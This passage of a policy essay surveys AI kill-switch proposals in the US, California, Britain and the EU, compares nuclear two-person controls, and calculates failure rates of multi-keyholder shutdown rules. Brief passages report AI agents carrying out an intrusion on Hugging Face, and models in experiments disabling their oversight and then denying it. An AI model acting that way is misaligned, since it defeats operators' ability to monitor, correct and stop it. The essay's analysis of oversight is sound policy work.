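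Paul's question is a good test of any such law. The House bill's thresholds deal with most of it, because few medical products depend on a model that cost over $100 million in computing power and also bring in $500 million a year. But the definition of a covered entity includes firms whose products incorporate someone else's model, so a very large medical software company could fall under the act. The bill's graduated scheme takes some account of this problem, since it includes moving dependent users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

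Paul's objection ended only the shortcut, and the bill could still have gone through committee, although The Sun wrote that he had "officially killed" Kennedy's attempt. The bill's chances in committee were poor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported a day earlier that Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. The other two were Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill.

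### The White House accord and the next Congress

President Trump chose a voluntary approach, signing an accord in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as mostly a set of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though it does not rule out regulation. An auditor might notice that a model ought to be stopped, but the accord cannot give anyone the authority to order a shutdown, because a company that ignores it breaks no law. To compel a shutdown, the administration still has only the kind of improvised power it used in June.

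The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 19 November Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI was urging the new majority to advance the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill will lapse if it is not law when the present Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could fix the drafting when they do.

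Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the bill's Republican co-sponsor matters a good deal. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* suggests that existing bipartisan bills could be a starting point, but some Democrats want much more than a kill switch. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence from the first day of the new Congress. A bill with those additions would be harder for Republicans to support.

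### California's change of mind

California nearly required a switch two years before Congress considered one. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began to train a large model. It would therefore have covered models that no customer had ever used, while the federal bill is unclear on whether it covers them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

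The following year he signed a milder law, SB 53, which does not require a shutdown capability. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists incident reporting within 15 days, whistleblower protection and civil penalties.

Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's attacks by AI agents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) treats this as a revival of part of the bill he had vetoed. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, possibly including a required "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable ones. An independent organisation would check continually that the switch works. These checks would fill a gap in the federal bill, under which the government verifies a shutdown only after ordering one. The order did not itself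 require any company to build a switch, and it did not mention a state power to use one.

Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November, and they went further than he had asked. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) explains that the report describes several layers of intervention instead of one on-off switch.

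The state's power would be a last resort. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that it would apply when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer "cannot or will not" contain it. Officials could therefore act before any harm had occurred, which the federal bill often prevents, but only after the developer had failed to contain the system. An order backed by penalties may move an unwilling developer, but it would not help if the developer had lost control of the system. In that case, the state would need the power to command someone else, such as the cloud company whose servers run it.

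The report also recommends that companies notify officials of most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and of imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. These deadlines affect the shutdown power because officials cannot order a halt to something they have not heard about. Under the federal bill, a company could lawfully wait two weeks to report an incident, and during that time the Secretary might not know there was a reason to order a shutdown.

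The quality of checks on the switch would depend on the auditors who carry them out. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, of the testing organisation METR, who told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, rather than letting companies choose them, and that it license auditors and revoke the licences of those who are not independent enough. Newsom's September order gives the state until May 2027 just to publish the criteria by which such organisations can apply.

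Newsom wanted the legislature to pass the necessary laws within 30 days, before he left office, but the legislative calendar left little time. The old session ended on 30 November, and all pending bills died. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, the day his successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli says that a special session in December is unlikely. On 1 December, Newsom announced that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws that have not been passed. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Becerra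 has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. California therefore looks at least as likely as the federal government to gain a shutdown power in 2027. That power would matter well beyond the state, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, according to Newsom's September order, and a company that shut down its model on the state's orders might well shut it down for everyone.

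### Britain and the European Union

The British amendment, still a proposal when lawyers described it in July, covers cases where a developer cannot stop its own system. A minister could instead order the data centre to be shut down and turn to the people who control its power supply, though such an order would be much less targeted.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest American fine.

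Article 93 resembles a product recall more than an emergency stop. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the article does not require action within hours. It also concerns the European market, so a provider could withdraw a model from every customer in Europe and keep it running in the United States or in its own research department.

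## How nuclear weapons are kept under more than one party's control

None of these laws and proposals would give a government a shutdown credential. If a government wanted a share in one, the obvious model would be nuclear weapons, which states have kept under multi-party control since the 1950s. Each of the controls on them guards against a particular failure, and several worked less well than the leaders who relied on them believed.

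### Always and never

A country that keeps nuclear weapons to deter attack needs them to always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former White House official, called this the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan, another political scientist, credits him with the phrase in a passage that the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces. Sagan thought that political leaders had asked the military to do the impossible.

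Feaver (2017) gave a Senate committee good reasons for both demands in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. An enemy that believed a surprise attack could leave the arsenal unusable would have a strong incentive to attack early in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorised explosion could start a war that threatens civilisation.

Measures that serve one demand often weaken the other. If a president lets local commanders fire without asking, an enemy can no longer disarm the country by killing the president, but a confused or disobedient commander can start a war. Feaver concludes that no balance stays right permanently, because technology and the behaviour of rival states keep changing.

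Some safeguards avoid most of this conflict. American warheads contain sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon has gone through the expected sequence of spin, gravity and altitude changes, so a bomb that falls off a trolley does not detonate. The harder cases involve people, who may act without orders or fail to act when ordered to.

### One person decides and many carry out

In the United States, the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The two-person rules apply after the president's decision. They help confirm that an order is genuine and stop anyone from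 launching without one.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the steps in a US nuclear launch order. The president first proves his identity with a code on a plastic card, nicknamed the "biscuit". This code cannot launch anything, though people often mistake it for the launch code. Officers in a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, then turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen war plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. Each launch crew opens a safe and compares the authentication codes with those on a sealed card.

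This procedure separates the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry it out. The president can order a launch but cannot fire a missile himself. The crew has the launch keys but not the unlock code, while the command centre can supply the code but has no authority to decide on its use. A rogue crew therefore could not launch without the code, and a thief could not launch with the president's card alone.

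Only the president holds the card used to prove his identity, and it has gone missing before. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later found it in a bin. A stranger could not have started a war with the card alone, but a president without it might have struggled to prove who he was in time. Analysts estimate that a president under attack would have less than ten minutes to decide.

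At the launch sites, the two-person rule guards against an officer acting alone. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys at the same moment to cast one vote, and a launch requires votes from two crews. This is a 2-of-2 rule within each crew and a 2-of-5 rule among the crews.

The 2-of-5 rule also protects against the opposite failure, since the missiles will still launch if some crews are dead or unwilling. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse without preventing a launch. This is true if the six make up three whole crews. But if four officers from different crews refused, only one crew could still vote, and the rule requires two. The number of people needed to block an action therefore depends on how the rule groups them, as well as on how many keys it requires. Even then, a refusal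 on the ground might not prevent a launch, because an airborne command post can launch the missiles if the ground centres are out of action.

None of this protects against a president who gives a bad order. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, past reforms tried to prevent an unauthorised launch, whereas current proposals try to prevent an unwise one. Officials have occasionally improvised a second check. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, made a similar request in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle notes that officers had no duty to follow either man's instructions. Milley told Congress that he was in the chain of communication, not the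 chain of command.

A lawful second key would need new rules. Feaver mentions proposals to make other cabinet members certify some launch orders, or to require consultation with Congress in specified situations. One bill listed by the Congressional Research Service would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war has not been declared. Supporters accept that such changes cannot apply when missiles are already on their way. Russian land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine missiles perhaps half that.

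Another weakness of sole authority is that the president may be dead or out of reach. In the 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this by giving some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The first permission, in 1956, covered only air defence. By 1959, certain commanders could respond to a major attack if they had no time or no means to reach him. Until 1968, standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country was responsible. Lyndon Johnson revised those orders that year on his advisers' recommendation. Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions, the last apparently in 1992. Better warning systems and communications had made it less risky to wait for the president.

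### A coded lock on the weapon

By the early 1960s, the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, some for allied aircraft and missiles. President John F. Kennedy's officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally disturbed soldier might try to fire one. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy was so worried that he halted further shipments until there were plans for locks.

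The lock they chose was the permissive action link, a device that blocks a weapon's firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. Kennedy ordered it for NATO in National Security Action Memorandum 160, which he issued on 6 June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes both his order and the advice behind it, from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things that such a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

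- stop a single disturbed individual;
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control;
- stop unauthorised use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat;
- keep a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing measures had dealt with part of the first problem, and that the available equipment would probably settle the rest and deter troops from unauthorised use. The equipment could not fully achieve the last aim, because anyone who captured a weapon would have time to work on the lock. Engineers would have to develop a weapon that destroyed itself if tampered with.

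Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened on a preset number. On some bombs that could not easily take this lock, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. The plugs would go into safes designed to destroy their contents.

Wiesner offered five versions of the programme. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. It covered weapons held by American forces as well as those held by allies, so he was evidently worried about his own troops too.

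Wiesner also had to reassure people who feared that a lock would make the weapons less dependable. He answered that the mechanism was too simple to cause much trouble, but admitted that a locked weapon would not work if the number failed to arrive from headquarters. If that risk seemed too high, commanders could give the number to the American officer who guarded the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as it was without a lock, but no better protected against that officer. Feaver distinguishes the hardware, such as the lock, from the "software", the rules about who holds the code, and the "wetware", the people. He thinks the rules matter more than the hardware and the people matter most.

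Memorandum 160 covered only weapons for NATO, not the long-range missiles in silos in the United States. Officials put off a decision on those missiles until they had a feasibility report, according to the entry for the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Submarine missiles got coded control devices later still. According to Knight-Boyle, American crews were technically able to launch without outside contact until 1997, when all the navy's missiles had these devices.

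### A key for each government

A coded lock helps a government control its own forces and its allies, but it gives an ally no say in what that government does. The dual key on the American Thor missile addressed that problem. A short history from Kirtland Air Force Base describes the deployment of 60 Thors to eastern England from August 1958. Royal Air Force crews manned the missiles, and Americans maintained the warheads. Britain and the United States each held one of two keys, so neither could fire a Thor without the other.

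For other American weapons on British soil, Britain had only promises. In 1952, the Truman administration agreed that using the bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Knight-Boyle reads those words as an escape clause, and a more formal agreement in 1958 had a similar one. The exception would have applied in a sudden crisis, when Britain would most have wanted a say. Rear Admiral John Gower (2019) is more generous. In *United Kingdom*, an account of British nuclear command, he writes that the prime minister had a role in authorising American strikes from Britain throughout. Both can be right, since a government can have a role in a decision without the power to prevent it.

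A physical key has no such exception, but it controls only the weapons that need it. Britain's veto covered 60 Thor missiles for about five years, until they left in 1963. It could not have stopped the United States from attacking the Soviet Union with other weapons. Britain had a broader right during the Second World War. Gower notes that, under a 1943 agreement, the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki needed approval from both the prime minister and the president.

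### Britain's reliance on procedure

Britain went on to manage its own nuclear weapons very differently. Its only remaining ones are on submarines, and George Allison's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* confirms that their Trident missiles have no permissive action links. Gower attributes this to the risk that a massive attack on such a small country could kill the prime minister and any deputies and wreck the means of sending an order. Every new prime minister therefore writes a sealed letter to the commander of each submarine, who may open it only after a long series of checks has established that such an attack has happened. The commander might be unable to follow its instructions if the missiles needed a code from London, so each submarine sails with everything it needs to fire them.

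The prime minister alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, as the president does in the United States, but two authorised people must handle the order at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the commander authenticate the message and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. These match the sets that two other officers used in the prime minister's presence. This makes it very hard for any individual to forge an order, but there is no coded lock to stop a whole crew acting together.

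Gower, a former senior official in charge of nuclear policy, is confident in the system. He reports that in more than 50 years it has never failed to deliver a test firing message when required. This is good evidence that a real order would get through, but the evidence that the system would prevent a launch without orders is mainly that no crew has tried one. Britain has also made a hasty launch less likely in peacetime by keeping its missiles untargeted and at several days' notice to fire, although a prime minister can shorten the notice period in a crisis.

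### Eight zeros

Memorandum 160 left out the American Minuteman silo missiles, which came into service in 1962 and grew to a force of 1,000. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, claimed that until 1977 the code that unlocked them was 00000000 and that every crew knew it.

When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Air Force denied it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the Air Force's statement that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied with extracts from Air Force documents.

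A panel in each underground launch centre had a row of small numbered wheels. Before turning the launch keys, a crew member moved a switch that sent the number on the wheels to the missiles. If the number was wrong, turning the keys would have no effect. A manual from June 1973 gives 00000000 as the setting "under normal conditions". This alone does not show that zeros were the launch code, because crews might have left the wheels at zero in peacetime and dialled in a secret number in war. But the manual's launch checklist includes moving the switch and has no step for changing the number, while the 1978 checklist has such a step.

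The strongest evidence is an official history for 1977 by Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles. According to this history, the command first had to remove the enabling code from a launch centre to stop the centre from firing independently. The command then installed new panels that would work only with a code sent in the launch order. The code must therefore have been in the centre before 1977. Blair selected these extracts, but he gives page references, so others can check them.

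The Air Force denied that the code was all zeros, but Blair has the stronger case on that point too. The exact digits hardly matter, because the crews knew the code and so it could not restrain them. A launch still required two officers and two votes, but the code added nothing to that protection.

In *The secret code is 00000000*, computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004) objected that an earlier note by Blair had confused permissive action links with other systems for controlling use. The objection is fair about the terms, because the Minuteman panel prepared a missile to accept a launch command, whereas a permissive action link blocks the weapon's own firing mechanism. In his 2015 reply, Blair does not call the panel a permissive action link, and the correction does not affect his account of the zeros.

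The 1977 change resulted from a staffing cut. According to Blair, Minuteman crews had long been sleeping on duty in breach of the two-person rule, and their superiors had let them. Strategic Air Command then decided to save money by employing fewer crews, who would have to work more often, and to let them nap during shifts. With one officer allowed to sleep, it could no longer claim to rely on the two-person rule, so it installed a code that the crew did not know.

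Civilian leaders seem to have known little of this. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) reports that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, told him he had been confident about the Minuteman locks at the time.

### How people get round a control they fear

Feaver's "paradox of control" fits this history. The more tightly leaders restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to get around the restriction, and their leaders may never find out. In the Minuteman case, a president worried about a rogue officer would have wanted the code kept far from the crew, while a commander worried about a nuclear attack would have wanted it close by in case the order arrived without it. Putting the code on the panel satisfied the commander and defeated the purpose of the lock, even though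 the lock stayed in place.

This explanation is an inference, because the documents Blair quotes don't give a motive for the zeros, but it matches the wider pattern. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) agreed with him that the perceived need to keep weapons ready for use had overridden concern for their safety, and that even presidents and defence secretaries were often unaware of the dangers.

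People who fear being unable to act can loosen controls openly. Eisenhower weakened his own sole authority out of much the same fear, but he did so through written orders with conditions, which Johnson could later revise because he knew what they were. Wiesner's plan to release the lock numbers to local custodians was equally open. Secretly bypassing a safeguard is worse because leaders keep relying on protection that no longer exists.

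A secret shortcut is also hard to find by reading the rules. On paper, Minuteman had both a coded lock and a two-person rule. An outsider would have had to read the launch checklist to learn that the code was useless, and visit at night to learn that one officer was asleep. Feaver says official reviews of nuclear command have found faulty rules and human problems more often than faulty equipment. By Blair's count, the Air Force logged nearly 1,500 reportable nuclear weapons incidents from 2009 to 2013, some of them deliberate breaches of safety rules. A high count may partly reflect honest reporting, which is better than leaving problems unreported, as happened with the sleeping crews.

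The staff of an AI company would be similarly tempted to share a password if they feared that a second keyholder would be unreachable when a model had to be stopped. Feaver warns against drastic technical fixes for such behaviour, because people may find new ways around them. He would rather spend money on better communications and other measures that give leaders more time to decide. These measures should also make it safer to require a second key, since people who trust the second keyholder to act in time have less reason to keep a copy of that key.

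## Why two keys prevent wrongful shutdowns and hinder needed ones

A two-key rule makes a missile harder to launch, so if nobody can reach the second keyholder, the missile stays in its silo and does no harm. The same rule makes a dangerous AI system harder to shut down, so if nobody can reach the second keyholder, the system keeps running and the emergency continues. Either keyholder can also block the shutdown by refusing. Under a strict dual-key rule, an operator would even need the government's consent to turn off its own product.

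The two-person rule suits actions that do great harm if taken wrongly and little harm if nobody takes them. Copying a model's weights is one example, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI developers, calls for operations on the weights to involve two authorised people. Starting a risky training run may be another. The 2024 report on computing power that Slashdot summarised suggested requiring several parties to approve such runs, and compared this to the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

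An emergency shutdown is different because it may be needed immediately. The SL5 standard reproduces guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people to approve an action "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety".

A kill switch still needs some protection against misuse, because people depend on the systems it stops. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two extremes for a system with several overseers: a shutdown could require all of them to agree, or any one of them could order it alone. The paper suggests that different systems may need different rules. Choosing a rule takes some arithmetic, because a rule that makes wrongful shutdowns rarer tends to make failures to shut down when needed more common, and vice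 versa.

### How often each rule fails

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have compared such rules for years, with sensors in place of people. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) defines the two errors they try to avoid: a dangerous failure, in which the system does not respond to a real hazard, and a spurious trip, in which it acts without one. For an AI kill switch, these are a missed shutdown and a wrongful one.

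Suppose that n parties hold keys and any k of them can shut the system down. They miss a needed shutdown if fewer than k act, which means that at least n − k + 1 fail to act. They cause a wrongful shutdown if at least k act when they should not. Let f be the probability that a holder fails to act in a real emergency, and w the probability that a holder acts wrongly in a given year. If the holders err independently of each other, then:

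$$P(\text{missed})=\sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n}\binom{n}{j}f^{j}(1-f)^{n-j}$$

$$P(\text{wrongful in a year})=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}w^{j}(1-w)^{n-j}$$

In an invented example, f is 0.1 and w is 0.01. If either of two holders can act alone, they miss an emergency only when both fail, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If both must act, they miss it when either fails, with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The other figures are calculated the same way.

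| Rule | Missed shutdown, per emergency | Wrongful shutdown, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Any one of two | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | 0.028 | about 0.0003 |

A second key that works as a veto almost doubles the chance of a missed shutdown. A second key that works as an alternative cuts that chance to a tenth, but almost doubles the chance of a wrongful shutdown. Requiring two of three keys keeps both risks fairly low.

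Plant engineers report the same ratios. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from a safety consultancy, says that requiring two devices to agree (two-of-two) makes a failure twice as likely as with a single device. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* says that a one-of-two arrangement has twice the potential for false alarms than a single device has. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* says that a two-of-three arrangement is three times as likely to fail as one-of-two and has three times as many spurious trips as two-of-two. In the example, these last two ratios are 2.8 and almost exactly 3.

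Real keyholders would not be equally reliable. Colgan and colleagues concluded that US officials could not lawfully cut a runaway system's power in time, which suggests that a government might fail more often than an operator. Suppose the government fails in half of all emergencies and the operator in one in ten. If either can act alone, they miss 5% of emergencies, so even an unreliable second party improves on the operator alone. If both must act, they miss 55%, so giving the unreliable party a veto makes the switch fail in most emergencies.

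Even the operator's one in ten may be too generous. Pilots can abandon a landing, and are supposed to if their approach is unstable. *The Law of Stop* cites a Flight Safety Foundation study which found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Presumably most of these approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots learn to carry on. Staff who have sat through several false alarms about a model could easily learn the same habit.

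### What each error costs

The best rule also depends on how often emergencies happen and how much harm each kind of error does. A rule's expected yearly harm is the chance of an emergency, times the chance of missing it, times the harm from a missed shutdown, plus the chance of a wrongful shutdown times the harm from one. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) describes the same trade-off in industrial plants, where designers weigh the safety they need against the frequency and consequences of spurious trips.

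Suppose the yearly chance of an emergency is 1%, and let R be the cost of a missed shutdown divided by the cost of a wrongful one. If a wrongful shutdown costs 1 unit, the expected yearly costs are:

- any one of two: 0.0001R + 0.0199
- both of two: 0.0019R + 0.0001
- any two of three: 0.00028R + 0.0003

Two of three is the cheapest rule when R is between about 0.12 and 109. Below that range, the cheapest rule is both of two, and above it, one of two, which lets either act alone. If a wrongful shutdown costs $100 million and a missed one costs $1 billion, two of three has an expected cost of about $0.3 million a year, against roughly $2 million for each of the other rules. If a missed shutdown costs $100 billion, one of two is cheapest at $12 million, against $28 million for two of three and $190 million for both of two.

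These limits depend on the chance of an emergency. If it is 10% a year instead of 1%, one of two becomes the best choice once R passes about 11. Two people who agree about the costs may therefore want different rules because they disagree about how likely an emergency is.

Some people think the harm from a missed shutdown would exceed any such range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that "if the Off Switch is pressed too late, humanity loses". On that view, any holder with good information should be able to act alone. Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act worry more about wrongful shutdowns. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". Even if he is right, rejecting the power could still be a mistake. In the example,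 the one-of-two rule produces about 200 wrongful shutdowns for every missed one, but it is still the best rule if a missed shutdown does enough harm.

Wrongful shutdowns can be expensive, though, for businesses that have built a model into their work. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. The damage can also continue after a shutdown ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which a court blocked as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". *The Law of Stop* recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico anyway, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

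Stopping a machine can cause an accident. In 2013, firefighters put out a fire on an oil train parked above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, which then slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Switching off a model that helps run a hospital could also be dangerous, so "safe failure", the plant engineers' term for a spurious trip, would not describe it well.

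It makes sense to require fewer keys for narrow stops than for broad ones, which tend to disrupt more bystanders. One person might suspend an account or slow a model down, while cutting off a whole data centre might take two of three keyholders. British trains have a similar rule. A passenger who pulls the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations the alarm only alerts the driver, who decides where it is safe to stop.

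A law could require designers to address both wrongful shutdowns and failures to shut down. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that the main international standard for plant shutdown systems requires designers to specify a rate of spurious trips, or shutdowns without cause, although many focus on failures to respond and hardly know the concept. Supporters of AI kill switches could make the same mistake if they test only whether the switch shuts the system down when it should.

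### When keyholders fail together

All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. Engineers account for shared failures with a common-cause factor, which *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines as the probability that a failure hits every working channel once it has hit one. If the factor is 30%, then 0.03 of each holder's 0.1 chance of failure is shared and 0.07 is separate. Two holders who can each act alone then miss an emergency with probability 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.035, which is three and a half times the earlier figure of 0.01.

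Adding more holders of the same kind hardly helps. If failures were independent, a third person able to act alone would cut the chance of a miss to 0.001, but shared failures keep it at 0.03 or higher no matter how many people are added. Shared errors also weaken the protection against wrongful shutdowns. If 30% of wrongful actions have a common cause, such as a forged warning that deceives everyone, the annual probability of a wrongful shutdown under the both-of-two rule is 0.003, about 30 times the earlier figure.

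The 30% figure is at the high end for machines. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital safety equipment in nuclear power plants, includes a scoring method whose results range from 0.001 to 0.3. The figure may be higher for people, because they watch each other as well as the danger.

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button. He died ten days later. Any passer-by could have stopped the escalator alone. If ten bystanders each failed to act one time in ten, independently of one another, all ten would fail in only one of every ten billion emergencies.

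A government and an operator would probably fail in many of the same cases, because both would rely on the operator's monitoring data. If the operator's monitors miss an escaping agent, neither acts, because neither has been alerted. A false alarm could also mislead both. The AI system may also corrupt the evidence. *The Law of Stop* notes that models that disabled their oversight in experiments denied it when questioned.

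Airlines are in a better position. They don't build their aircraft, but they have their own engineers and flight data, and an independent investigator examines accidents. Customers of an AI company cannot inspect its model, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why a regulator should have sources of information besides the AI's developer. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A regulator that relied on OpenAI for information would probably have been late too, whereas one that also heard from victims could have started looking sooner. European law currently requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the provider first and the authorities afterwards. *The Law of Stop* proposes telling both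 at once, which would take little effort and make the two less likely to make the same mistakes.

### One key to stop, two to restart

Stopping and restarting can follow different rules. Restarting is the dangerous action, more like a launch, so it makes sense to require two keys for it. Either the government or the operator can then stop a system, but both must agree to restart it. The chance of a missed shutdown is as low as under the one-of-two rule, and the parties can examine the evidence properly while the system is off.

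Aviation regulators also separate the two decisions, although one authority makes both. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. The order set no date for the aircraft's return, and the agency lifted it in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections that every aircraft needed before flying again. *The Law of Stop* reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that settles who may authorise a restart or on what evidence.

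The weakness of this arrangement is that a restart veto can prolong a mistaken stop, because the party that made the mistake has to admit it before the system can run again. An official who approves a restart may be blamed if something goes wrong, but will seldom be blamed for waiting another week. Suppose a mistaken stop that should have lasted a day lasts 18 days, as the June suspension did, and the harm grows in proportion. If the chance of an emergency is 1% a year, a missed shutdown would have to do almost 2,000 times as much harm as a one-day mistake for letting either party stop the system to be better than requiring two of three.

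*The Law of Stop* proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the government shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who can certify that the operator has met them. Expiry limits the damage from a mistaken order, but a dangerous system could be restarted because an official missed a deadline. It would be safer to keep the system off when the deadline passes and send the dispute to a court or another independent body that must decide within days.

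### Permits that lapse unless both renew

A run permit comes closest to nuclear practice, because both parties must act for the dangerous activity to continue. If the operator and the government must both renew the permit every day, only one of them has to refuse for the system to stop. The system also stops if a keyholder is dead, asleep or cut off, whereas with an ordinary kill switch the same absence could leave it running.

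Most detailed proposals build the permit check into the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small circuits spread through each chip, each of which would block an essential part of the chip's work unless it had recently received authorisation. The design relies on permits because an "off" signal can't dependably reach shielded chips in unknown places with no internet connection. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or a treaty body would issue the licences that keep chips running. These schemes could work with a single authority, so a second signature would have to be added.

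Requiring both parties to renew permits makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each party fails to renew once in 10,000 times. With daily permits, the two parties must make 730 renewals a year, and the chance of at least one accidental stop is about 7%. Weekly permits cut this to about 1%, but the system could then run for up to a week after one party had decided to stop it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests storing several licences on a chip to avoid needless interruptions, but each stored licence adds to the delay before a refusal takes effect.

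In several designs, including the one in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence covers an amount of computation instead of a period of time, so a chip that works slowly can run for longer on the same licence. Licences are useful against a system that nobody can reach, but because a licence can take a long time to run out, a fast-moving emergency still needs a direct stop command.

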